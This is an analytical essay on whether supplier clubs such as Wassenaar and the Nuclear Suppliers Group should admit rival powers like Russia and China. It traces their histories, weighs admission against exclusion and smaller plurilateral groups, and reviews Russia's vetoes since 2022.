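# Whether supplier clubs should admit rival powers: Russia in Wassenaar, China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China in a club for AI chips

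## How supplier clubs work and how Russia and China came to sit in some of them

A supplier club, officially called a multilateral export control regime, is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common export controls and apply them through their national laws. Four such clubs exist, for nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms. All four also cover dual-use goods, which are civilian products with a military use. A state achieves little by refusing a dangerous sale if a competitor takes the order. The clubs exist largely to stop competitors from doing this, which specialists call backfilling.

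The clubs decide by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. This matters most when a member or candidate is a rival, a state whose security interests conflict with those of most other members. Admitting a rival increases the club's coverage, the share of capable suppliers that have agreed to control an item, but it also lets the rival limit the club's depth, meaning how strict and up to date the controls are. Russia belongs to three of the four clubs and has blocked new controls in them since 2022. China belongs to one, where it has blocked India's admission. Anyone who proposes a club of states that supply chips for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide whether to admit China.

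### How a control comes about

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the club for conventional arms and dual-use goods, any member can propose an entry for the control list, the agreed list of goods, software and technology that members export only under licence. Government specialists discuss the proposal in the Experts Group, while a General Working Group handles policy. Both groups make recommendations to the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held once a year in Vienna. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, describes these bodies and the small secretariat that supports them.

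Most entries are narrow. Members revised the controls on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, among others, at their December 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they considered no longer militarily significant. Deletions require consensus, as additions do, so a single member can block the removal of an obsolete control or the adoption of a new one.

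*Initial Elements* (1996), the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, requires consensus for all decisions and, in a separate article, for the admission of new members. NTI's profile of Wassenaar misleadingly says that members have no veto over revisions to the lists. Members have discretion in how they apply a list, but they cannot change it if another member objects.

A plenary decision has no effect on an exporter until a government writes it into national law. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the clubs' guidelines and lists as politically rather than legally binding. A member that ignores them breaks a promise to its partners but does not violate a treaty. The European Union (EU) bases its export control law on the lists, and many non-members also use them. Some clubs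 recognise such states as adherents, which follow the rules without a seat or a vote.

Once the control is in national law, a company that wants to export the item applies to its government for a licence. That government alone decides, but Wassenaar members have to share information about their decisions. When a member refuses a licence for an item on the sensitive part of the dual-use list, it notifies the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. It reports refusals for less sensitive dual-use goods in a summary twice a year. One member may still approve a sale that another has refused. If the item is sensitive and the refusal is less than three years old, the approving state has to report the approval to the other members, again within 60 days.

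These notices cover only sales to states outside the club. A government that refuses to sell to a fellow member does not have to tell the others, so once a rival joins, members no longer have to report to one another about sales to it.

The controls also apply to an item whatever its destination. In a June 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI contrasts them with trade sanctions, which single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement promised that it would "not be directed against any state or group of states". Licensing officers still look at where a shipment is going, and members can share a policy towards a particular country, as they did towards Iran in the 1990s. But it is hard to see how a club with this rule could openly adopt a control meant to hold back one of its own members, even if that member did not veto it.

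### The four clubs and who belongs to them

The figures below are those of Brockmann and Héau for the end of 2023. Wassenaar still had 42 members in December 2025.

| Club | Founding year | Subject | Members | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1974 or 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use goods | 48 | Yes | Yes, since 2004 | No, application pending |
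| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods and technology for chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU | No | No, application stalled | Yes, since 2018 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles and drones that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 35 | Yes | No, application stalled | Yes, since 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | Yes | No, application stalled | Yes, since 2017 |

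SIPRI publications give different founding years for the NSG, 1974 in Brockmann and Héau and 1975 in the 2026 backgrounder. Both are defensible. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with the help of a reactor that Canada had sold it for peaceful use, and later that year Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, began secretly approaching other suppliers. They first met in London in April 1975 and completed their guidelines that November. A CIA World Factbook entry, reproduced in Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, lists 1974 as the year the group was founded and 1975 as the year it took effect.

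The diplomatic papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) show why the NSG decides by consensus. The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders, so the group included a rival from its first meeting. Kissinger's advisers assumed that Moscow should take part, although it was not yet a major nuclear exporter. But the demand for a veto came from France, a US ally that sold nuclear technology, had refused to sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and feared that the other suppliers would isolate it. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so in April 1975 Kissinger assured the French foreign minister that the group would act by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay confidential.

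US officials understood what they were conceding. When French diplomats remarked that the result would be the least common denominator, the American negotiator George Vest replied that this was the nature of such activities. Canada wanted suppliers to insist on full-scope safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only those a supplier helped to build. France refused, and the guidelines of 1975 left the requirement out. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because of this dispute. It adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had changed minds. The main obstacle in this case was France, which West Germany had joined by 1977, so the presence of a rival does not explain every shallow or late control.

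### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), targeted communist countries by restricting sales of military and dual-use goods to them. It operated from about 1950, and its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of the NATO states. Like its successors, it had no treaty. It ran from an annex of the US embassy in Paris with a staff of about 30.

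COCOM lost its target when the Cold War ended. From 1990 it helped Eastern European states set up their own export controls. At a summit in Vancouver in April 1993, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to work on removing the obstacles that kept Russia out of the world market in high technology. COCOM's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, before they had a replacement, but kept applying their restrictions in the meantime. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, a group of 28 countries with the working name "New Forum" agreed on the principles of a successor in September 1995. The new club, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was established that December and named after the suburb of The Hague where the negotiators reached agreement. In July 1996 its 33 members, including Russia and Ukraine, adopted the founding text.

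Russia had to meet conditions to join Wassenaar as a founding member. The criteria for candidates include effective export controls and a policy of not selling arms to countries whose behaviour gives cause for concern. In the mid-1990s the United States was most concerned about Iran, which Russia was arming. Lynn Davis, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that Russia had to stop these sales before it could join, but she also called Russian membership "everybody's goal", according to *Arms Sales Criticized* in The Moscow Times.

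Yeltsin told Clinton in September 1994 that Russia would end its arms sales to Iran. In June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, put the terms into a confidential memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* sets them out. Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would complete its existing deliveries by the end of 1999. It also gave the United States a list of every pending deal, which reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, a submarine, torpedoes and aerial bombs. The list was meant to stop Russia from adding sales later and claiming that they predated the agreement. In return the United States supported Russia as a founder of the new club. It also assured Russia that it would take appropriate steps to avoid sanctions over the listed deals, which American agencies had reviewed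 and found not to require any. Although the memorandum was confidential, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on 1 July that the Iran deal would make Russia a founding member of COCOM's successor.

The clearest statement of what Western governments hoped to gain is Davis's press conference after the December 1996 plenary, recorded in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting* (1996). Iraq had assembled a vast arsenal before the 1991 Gulf War, and some of the club's members had supplied it. Davis wanted members to report their arms deliveries so that they would notice the next build-up in time. She also wanted common policies towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The argument for admitting Russia was that neither aim made much sense without it, because it was a large arms exporter with customers of its own.

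Davis overstated the club's coverage when she told reporters that all participating countries had policies against transferring arms or dual-use goods to Iran. This was true at most of new contracts, because the memorandum let Russia keep delivering on old ones for three more years. A Russian submarine reached Iran in 1997 under a 1988 contract.

There were also signs from the start that members' commitments were shallow. The United States had wanted members to report on a wider range of weapons, including ground-to-air missiles, but Davis acknowledged that other countries, which she did not name, had resisted. France, a US ally, joined Russia and Ukraine in a footnote to the founding text that described the dual-use list as a reference list to help in the selection of goods. That is weaker than the main text, in which members undertake to control every item on the list.

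In 1999 Russia told the United States that its deliveries to Iran would run past the deadline. It formally withdrew from the memorandum in November 2000, citing the text's recent publicity in the American press, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia kept its seat in Wassenaar. The promise was bilateral, and the club's founding text has a rule for admitting members but no procedure for expelling them. Once Russia was a member, the United States could no longer offer admission as an inducement or withhold it as a penalty.

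### China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China took longer to join the NSG. In 1995 the United States asked it to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, an older and looser group of nuclear exporters that interprets the NPT's rules on supply. China chose the Zangger Committee, which it joined in 1997, because it was supplying a power reactor to Pakistan at Chashma. Pakistan has not signed the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards, which the NSG required of any buyer but the Zangger Committee did not.

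China adopted most of the NSG's rules years before it became a member. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told Congress in May 2004 that American negotiators had urged China to control dual-use nuclear goods and offered it the NSG's own list, which already existed in Chinese (*State Dept. Recommends Broader Nonproliferation Role for China*, 2004). He said the Chinese replied that they could not slavishly copy what others had done, but the list they published in 1998 matched the NSG's down to the indentations. By then, China's written rules already provided much of the coverage that membership was supposed to bring, with the major exception of full-scope safeguards.

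China applied to join the NSG on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines once admitted and to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in its own law. On 4 May it agreed to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma. Two weeks later Wolf defended the application before sceptical legislators, whose questions are recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

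The main objection to admitting China was its sale of a new reactor to Pakistan. The sale was contrary to the NSG's guidelines, but the group exempts contracts that a state signed before joining, much as Kissinger had promised France in 1975. Wolf said that his government would have preferred no such sale, but that the reactor itself would be under IAEA inspection and China had promised to provide the details. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the committee, foresaw that China might later present further reactors as "follow on contracts" under the same exemption, and he asked for a written account of exactly what the deal covered before China was admitted. China was able to keep its contract with Pakistan when it joined, although Russia had been required to promise to wind down its trade with the client that worried Washington.

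Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman, who called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology, also asked how its entry might hinder the NSG's work. Lantos feared that it would stall any further tightening of the rules. Wolf conceded that nothing in diplomacy is certain, but he pointed to China's seven years of cooperation in the Zangger Committee and to a Chinese policy paper of December 2003 whose positions were close to those of most NSG members. He also compared China with Russia, which had already caused difficulties in the NSG, probably, he thought, to protect its nuclear trade with India. He did not expect the same of China, because such supply relationships were "not an issue" for it.

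This was the weakest part of his case. China had chosen to join the Zangger Committee because its rules did not affect Chinese trade with Pakistan, so China's good conduct there was a poor test of how it would behave in a group whose rules did. China's supply relationship at Chashma was the kind Wolf had in mind when he spoke of Russia and India. Neither Hyde nor Lantos mentioned in his opening statement that China might veto a new member, as it later did with India.

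Wolf's positive argument was stronger. He argued that governments settled the important questions of nuclear export control in the NSG, and that a supplier of China's size ought to face them there. Chinese officials would regularly hear the views of 40 other governments. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*, he also maintained that fellow members would be better placed to press China than outsiders were. NTI's *China Enters Nuclear Suppliers Group* added that China could use its new partnerships to improve the controls on transfers of nuclear and dual-use technology. More immediately, the Bush administration told Beijing that it expected Chinese support for two American proposals inside the group, a ban on further transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and a requirement that buyers accept stricter IAEA inspections.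 Judging by Wolf's account, the administration did not make this support a condition.

Estonia, Lithuania and Malta applied at the same time as China. Russia supported China but was reluctant to admit the two Baltic states, so 21 EU governments asked to discuss all four candidates together at the plenary. This meant that nobody could count on a quick approval for China alone, though Wolf did not describe it as a bargain. The plenary, in Gothenburg, Sweden, admitted all four at the end of May 2004. They became full members on 10 June, after each confirmed in an exchange of letters that it would follow the rules, and China went ahead with the reactor.

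### Why China's other applications stalled

In the same decade, China applied to the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, but none has admitted it. SIPRI attributes this to members' continuing concern about China's proliferation record and to China's declining interest as a result.

The 2004 hearing helps explain why the nuclear club viewed China more favourably than the other clubs did. Wolf told the committee that the vast majority of American sanctions against Chinese companies concerned missile and chemical exports, and only a small part concerned nuclear goods. Lantos drew the same distinction, calling China's recent nuclear record positive but accusing it of still permitting chemical and biological exports. Some asked why the United States did not make NSG membership depend on better behaviour in all these fields. Wolf answered that adding a condition at the last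 moment would achieve nothing on missiles and would end the nuclear cooperation. That choice left China's missile and chemical record to count against it in the clubs that cover those exports.

Supplier clubs decide on membership by consensus, so every member must agree to admit an applicant, and a club can leave an application pending for years without formally rejecting it. SIPRI does not say which governments objected.

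China's attitude to the clubs has since been mixed. Brockmann and Héau note that in 2023 it continued to criticise them at the United Nations, with the support of several developing states, for restricting exports meant for peaceful uses. In a policy paper of late 2025, however, the Chinese government emphasised its active part in the NSG and its contacts with the other three clubs. Meanwhile, China has built up its own export controls, including on critical minerals, and according to SIPRI their scope goes far beyond anything on the clubs' lists.

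## Three positions: admit the rival, keep it out, or build a smaller group beside the club

In June 2026 Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI suggested that members of the supplier clubs review China's pending applications to the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Most other proposals since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 have favoured working without rival powers. Some analysts want a new club that neither Russia nor China could join. Others would keep the existing clubs and have a smaller group of members agree on further controls outside them.

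Members can keep China out of the three clubs by not acting on its applications. Russia already has seats, and the clubs have no procedure for expelling it, so the other members can avoid its veto only by acting outside them.

### Admitting the rival

The case for admission begins with backfilling, where one supplier makes a sale that another has refused, which can make the refusal pointless. William Reinsch, a former US Commerce Department official, borrows a comparison for this in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He writes that controls by a single country are like "damming half the river".

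*Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige, describes a case of backfilling from the 1990s, when China began Project 909 to develop its own chips. Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold China sensitive chipmaking equipment before US regulators had finished discussing whether to license American companies to do the same. The episode shows how quickly backfilling can happen. It doesn't show that admitting a rival would prevent it, because the sellers came from US allies that helped to found Wassenaar.

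The Australia Group better illustrates the gap that an absent rival leaves. Russia and China can both supply goods on its control list, and neither has agreed to follow it. Only the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons limit their sales, and these leave out many dual-use products, according to *Multilateral export controls*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. The institute warns that clubs that restrict membership may encourage a parallel market, in which outsiders sell under their own guidelines.

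Supporters of admission also expect membership to change a rival's habits, as the Bush administration did with China in 2004. The rival's officials would help to write the technical entries and then have to enforce them at home. Macartney (2023), in *Evolving Threats, Un-evolving Solutions*, describes the hope behind the post-Cold War clubs that states with poor export records would "rise to the level of responsible behavior" of the other members. She thinks this hope failed, and that Russia used its better access to Western technology to strengthen its armed forces. Bromley and Maletta find a more encouraging precedent in India and Mexico, which once saw the clubs as barriers to advanced technology but each later sought and gained membership of at least one. This shows that sceptics can come to want membership, but it is weaker evidence of how they behave once admitted.

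Another argument is that a club without rivals can lack legitimacy, because it can look like an embargo or a cartel of rich exporters. China has taken this complaint to the UN General Assembly, where in 2022 it introduced a resolution criticising "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and favouring universal, non-discriminatory agreements. The resolution passed with 88 votes. The Elcano Royal Institute considers the criticism unfair and a universal club unworkable, but it acknowledges that many states share the complaint.

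Membership would not necessarily end it. Russia and South Africa belong to the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar, yet both voted for China's resolution. But the institute also observes that such states more often criticise the clubs they do not belong to and keep silent when others criticise their own. If so, admitting a rival may at least keep it quiet about that club.

Bromley and Maletta use all these arguments to some extent, but they worry that governments now restrict exports too much, for reasons unrelated to the spread of weapons, whereas Western governments debating whether to admit Russia in the 1990s and China in 2004 worried that a rival would sell too much. China has used its controls on critical minerals to respond to American technology restrictions and tariffs, and has used export controls to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. The United States has used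 its own controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. If this continues, Bromley and Maletta argue, other states will stop trusting that export controls serve a common security purpose.

They reason that small steps towards including China "might encourage China to step back" from controls that go beyond the agreed lists. In the long term, China might also bring its remaining controls into line with those lists. They call this "highly challenging" at present and concede that China may keep using its controls coercively whatever others do, because it has discovered how much power they give it.

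The weak point is that a control list sets only a minimum, so a member may restrict as many other goods as it likes. The United States did so for years while it was the leading member of all four clubs. Admission would therefore not oblige China to drop any of its controls on minerals. Wassenaar's members promise in its founding text not to impede genuine civil trade, which would give other members grounds for complaint against China, but they have no means of enforcing that promise. Bromley and Maletta describe Russia's vetoes as arguably the clubs' most significant challenge, yet they do not consider what China might do with a veto in three more clubs.

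### Keeping the rival out

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) make the fullest case for exclusion in *COCOM's daughter?*, published three months after the invasion of Ukraine. They propose a new club of "techno-democracies" to handle what the four existing clubs cannot. Kevin Wolf (not the John Wolf who defended China's NSG application) was the US assistant secretary for export administration until 2017, and Emily Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University.

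They complain first that under the consensus rule the least willing member decides how strict a control will be. Russia chaired the MTCR in the year it invaded Ukraine, a fellow member. Wolf and Weinstein expected even the clubs' traditional work against the spread of weapons to suffer, because Russia and its allies cause many of the problems. The Elcano Royal Institute lends some support by finding the Australia Group, which strategic competitors never joined, more efficient than the other clubs.

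Members also tell one another things that a rival could use. A notice of refusal shows that a certain buyer is looking for a certain item, and a debate among technical experts shows which technologies other governments consider militarily important. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much members already withhold for this reason, because the clubs keep these exchanges confidential. Wolf and Weinstein report that the allies who imposed controls on Russia in 2022 built up information-sharing, joint enforcement and personal contacts in months rather than the years this would normally take. The emergency probably contributed as much to this as Russia's absence did.

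The third premise is that a club needs a common purpose. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, puts "a shared problem" first among the requirements for founding one. Wolf and Weinstein list problems that they think democracies share and the existing clubs cannot address:

- China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies
- the vulnerability of allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to violate human rights
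- the Chinese and Russian policy of drawing on Western civilian technology for their defence industries

Wassenaar's members have agreed that it will not be directed against any state, which rules out most of this. Until 2022, many allied governments also lacked the legal power to control exports of much beyond the clubs' lists. When they responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they showed that they could change those laws.

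Wolf and Weinstein would start with a modest control. Members would require a licence for unlisted goods sold to military users in countries under an arms embargo. The United States and some allies already had some form of this rule. In return, members would remove most export control barriers to trade among themselves, and most American rules that reach beyond US territory would no longer apply to their exports. Each member would need the legal authority to impose controls on specific countries, including China and Russia, and would need to spend more on specialists and enforcement.

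Benson and Mouradian, in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023), want a still broader body, an "Economic and Technology Security Regime" whose members would combine export controls with investment screening and coordinate their supply chains and industrial strategies. They weighed five options and found serious drawbacks and no obvious best choice. According to WorldECR (2023), a trade journal, members of the US Congress have introduced bills that encourage the government to explore a body like COCOM, in which the United States and the EU would coordinate limits on sensitive technology exports to China.

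But leaving out rivals does not by itself give the remaining states a common purpose. Lewis warns that preserving American technological dominance is not a shared problem and that a campaign to decouple from China has limited appeal in Europe and parts of Asia. Vaughan and Feng (2022) make a similar argument against Wolf and Weinstein in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*. They note that even in the Cold War, the allies' commercial interests forced Washington to shorten the list of goods it wanted COCOM to restrict. China trades far more with the world than the Soviet Union did and poses less of a direct threat to many US allies. Vaughan and Feng conclude that a successor to COCOM would probably have narrower support and weaker restrictions.

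COCOM's record is mixed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the committee's expansion over time weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A club's controls can evidently weaken as it grows, even if it never admits a rival.

Bromley and Maletta add that proposals for alternative clubs have gained little support, which they take as a sign of the existing clubs' unique role. It could equally mean that founding a club is hard. Wolf and Weinstein anticipated this difficulty when they wrote that few issues are as clear as one country's brutal invasion of another.

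### Building a smaller group beside the club

Under the third approach, members keep the old club's list as a common minimum, and a smaller group adds to it. The additions are plurilateral controls, which are matching national rules that some members adopt without a decision by the whole club. This approach overlaps with exclusion. Wolf and Weinstein also want to keep the existing clubs, and Wolf (2023) presented both ideas to a US Senate committee in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. The practical difference is whether the smaller group needs its own charter and mission.

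The first reason to keep the old club is that much of its work continues. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024), which records a discussion among European officials, academics and industry representatives in October 2023, notes that members were still reviewing guidelines and exchanging good practice normally. Altynay Junusova and Reinsch, in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, warn that dissolving the club could undermine the national laws that rely on its list. Bromley and Maletta credit Wassenaar with giving governments a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) that they later adopted outside it.

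The second reason applies to the most advanced goods, which few countries can make. Reinsch favours "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the states that produce it. His model is the chip controls that the United States announced on 7 October 2022. They were unilateral at first, but over the following months Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan agreed with Washington to impose similar ones. A small group can reach consensus more easily and still include the relevant producers. Lewis sees a precedent in the MTCR, which began with a few states that made the technology and shared political principles. He attributes Wassenaar's larger membership to the politics of the 1990s, when the West was enlarging NATO and trying to engage Russia, and sees no such incentive now.

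Proposals differ on how permanent the smaller group should be. The Elcano Royal Institute wants a standing mechanism through which EU states and suppliers such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom would coordinate stricter criteria and more accurate lists. These governments could also discuss matters outside the clubs' remit, such as investment in sensitive technology. A former US National Security Council official wanted something looser. She said the United States should abandon the current model and work with "a smaller set of countries" on one technology at a time (Export Compliance Daily, *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*, 2022).

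The Chaudfontaine participants were less enthusiastic about mini-regimes. They rated several possible futures by how likely they were and how well they would serve non-proliferation, leaving economic advantage aside. Some judged mini-regimes the most likely outcome and observed that they already existed in practice. Others judged them among the least desirable, because controls would increasingly differ from country to country. Such differences are a particular weakness within the EU, because a company in a member state with strict controls can ship an item freely to another member state, and someone may then export it from there under looser rules.

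Another question is how long a technology stays in few hands. Reinsch acknowledges that the United States was fortunate with chipmaking tools, because the other producers were few and friendly, and that other technologies may have more producers. Junusova and Reinsch add that governments need an accurate map of the companies involved, or they will leave out important suppliers. By their count, fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Admitting Russia or China would not strengthen oversight in most of those countries.

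### When does a larger membership make a club shallower?

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) explains why a new member can make agreement harder. A veto player is anyone who must consent before a policy can change, and under the consensus rule every member of a supplier club is one. The club can therefore make only those changes that every member prefers to the existing rules. A new member may rule out some of these changes but cannot add any.

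Suppose governments can set a control's strictness anywhere from 0 to 10, and the present rule is 3 (the numbers are invented). The members' preferred levels run from 6 to 9, and each member accepts any rule closer to its preferred level than the present one. The member that prefers 6 will accept anything between 3 and 9, and so will the stricter members, so the club can agree on any level up to 9. Admitting a state that prefers 7 does not change this. But a state that prefers 4 will accept nothing above 5, so admitting it lowers the strictest rule the club can agree on from 9 to 5. A state that prefers 2 would block any tightening.

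How far a newcomer's preferences are from those of the other members matters more than whether it is an ally. An ally can still be among the states that want the weakest controls, as France was in 1975.

The order of admission matters too. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) find that when an organisation's founders admit other states one after another according to their preferences, this "dramatically mitigates" the trade-off between breadth (how many states take part) and depth. They checked their claims against the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements.

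In a supplier club, the founders could tighten the rule from 3 to 8 on the scale before admitting the state that prefers 4. The newcomer could not then loosen the rule, because the other members would also have vetoes. China joined the NSG in this way, 12 years after the group had adopted full-scope safeguards, whereas Russia was present when Wassenaar's members wrote their first list. Starting small protects the controls a club already has, but a late entrant can still block additions, which a list of advanced technology constantly needs.

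*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises a similar concern about organisations that operate by consensus. Even if starting with many members does not make cooperation shallower, each later enlargement may make further cooperation harder.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that a broader agreement need not be shallower. He uses a bargaining model to show that, for a broad class of problems, the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can accept different levels, reluctant ones need not hold back the rest. He also notes that the founders of major institutions often did not start with a small group of enthusiasts. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took in India in 1948, although India was among the world's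 most protectionist states, and the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members.

A supplier club partly fits both descriptions. All members share one list, so the assumption Gilligan criticises holds and a reluctant member can keep the list short. But each member makes its own licensing decisions and may control additional goods under its own laws. Under plurilateral controls, willing members use this freedom to set a stricter level than the rest, so these controls are the closest equivalent to the arrangement in Gilligan's model.

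The depth of an international agreement also has more than one dimension, as Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* For example, a supplier club can list many goods while its members report little to one another. A rival might block additions to the list but accept better reporting, or the reverse.

These theories cover the drawbacks of broad membership more fully than its benefits. Members of a trade agreement can profit from lower tariffs among themselves even if other countries stay out, but one outsider may be able to undo what the members of a supplier club have agreed.

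### A worked example

In this invented example, a club of allies covers 80% of the world's supply of certain goods and adopts nine of ten proposed controls. If it admits a rival that has the other 20%, it covers all of the supply but adopts only three of the controls. Assume the ten controls are equally important, everyone keeps to what they agree, and a control applied by every supplier is worth one point.

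If each supplier's refusal helps in proportion to its share of supply, a control covering 80% of supply is worth 0.8 points. The allies alone adopt nine controls and score 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, while with the rival they adopt three and score 3 × 1 = 3. Excluding the rival therefore scores higher, and the larger club would need at least eight controls to change that.

Now suppose the rival can serve every buyer the allies turn away. Admitting the rival is then the better choice, because the allies' nine controls stop nobody and earn no points, while the three that the rival has also accepted still earn three.

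| Arrangement | Controls adopted | Score if each refusal helps in proportion to its share | Score if the rival can serve every buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies only | 9 at 80% of supply | 7.2 | 0 |
| Rival admitted | 3 at 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rival admitted, allies add six controls of their own | 3 at 100% and 6 at 80% | 7.8 | 3.0 |

Most real goods lie between these extremes. In the example, the two choices are equal when the rival can replace about 58% of what the allies refuse to sell, because 7.2 × (1 − 0.58) is roughly 3. The rival would have to more than triple its sales, from 20% of the original market to about 67%. That may be easy for a common chemical but much harder, at least in the short term, for a machine that takes years to develop. The same rival can therefore be worth admitting to a club for one kind of goods but not another.

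The last row shows why many analysts favour a smaller group beside the club. On these assumptions, it does at least as well as either alternative in both cases. But this depends on all the allies adopting the six additional controls without the old club's authority. Some may lack the legal power, and others may not want to provoke the rival. In the proportional case, the smaller group beside the club beats exclusion only if the states that adopt the extra controls hold more than 70% of supply. At 60%, it scores 3 + 6 × 0.6 = 6.6, less than the 7.2 the allies would score in a club of their own.

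### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

The case for exclusion depends heavily on the fall from nine controls to three, and a count of vetoes is not enough to measure that fall. Junusova and Reinsch write that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and Bromley and Maletta stress that negotiations are often lengthy even without a Russian veto. Some of the controls Russia has blocked might therefore have failed or arrived late anyway. Judging the case requires knowing which controls members would have adopted without Russia and how much those controls matter.

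A veto also does less harm if the other members can work around it. How much harm remains depends on how many of them adopt the blocked control nationally, how long they take, and whether their rules match closely enough that exporters cannot exploit the differences. Members have less reason to found a new club if nearly all the important suppliers adopt the control, but excluding the rival looks better if only a few do.

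Supporters of admission have to show that membership would restrain the rival. In the example, the larger club has full coverage because the rival is assumed to honour the three controls it accepts. If the rival signs them and sells anyway, coverage falls to 80% and admission scores 2.4 against 7.2 in the proportional case. If such a rival can supply every buyer, neither arrangement achieves anything. Even a rival that honours the controls might have behaved just as well outside the club, and then its good conduct would not justify giving it a veto.

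The trade-off might depend as much on the club's rules as on the rival. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* argues that debates about reform focus on membership and institutional design and neglect the processes that determine how well a club performs. But some design choices could ease the trade-off. Members could admit a rival as an adherent, or give it a seat without a veto over new entries, and so gain its coverage while giving up less depth. The rival would have to accept such terms, and a large supplier may refuse if it knows how much the others need its cooperation.

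## What Russia has blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022

Between its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the end of 2025, Russia reportedly blocked several of the larger proposals made in Wassenaar, on quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, as well as Montenegro's application to join. It allowed smaller changes that it could have vetoed. Members changed the control lists at all four plenaries in that period and announced new controls at three of them. They were due to meet again in December 2026, but no results were public by 4 December.

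### What the plenaries adopted

After each plenary, the chair publishes a statement with examples of what members agreed, so "None announced" in this table means only that the chair mentioned nothing of the kind.

| Plenary and chair | New controls | Controls updated or clarified | Controls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Ireland | Supersonic flight technology; motors for submarine propulsion | High-performance computers, certain lasers, submunitions and grenades, satellite navigation jammers, inertial measurement equipment | None announced |
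| 2023, India | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, optical sensors, some rocket propulsion, encryption | None announced |
| 2024, Italy | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for producing metal alloy powders | Control systems for submersibles, directed energy weapons, substrates for chipmaking | None announced |
| 2025, Japan | None announced | Lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, ceramic composites | Certain temperature sensors; underwater vision and light systems |

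The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because the pandemic had prevented the annual meetings. Members had submitted 105 national proposals for that year's review of the lists, according to Brockmann in SIPRI's chapter on 2022. The Irish chair gave only a few examples of the outcome in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Members adopted new controls. They also confirmed three older ones, on sub-orbital craft, technology for the lawful interception of communications, and digital investigation tools, and removed the notes about their validity. Russia could have blocked these decisions but did not, even though the plenary came nine months after the invasion.

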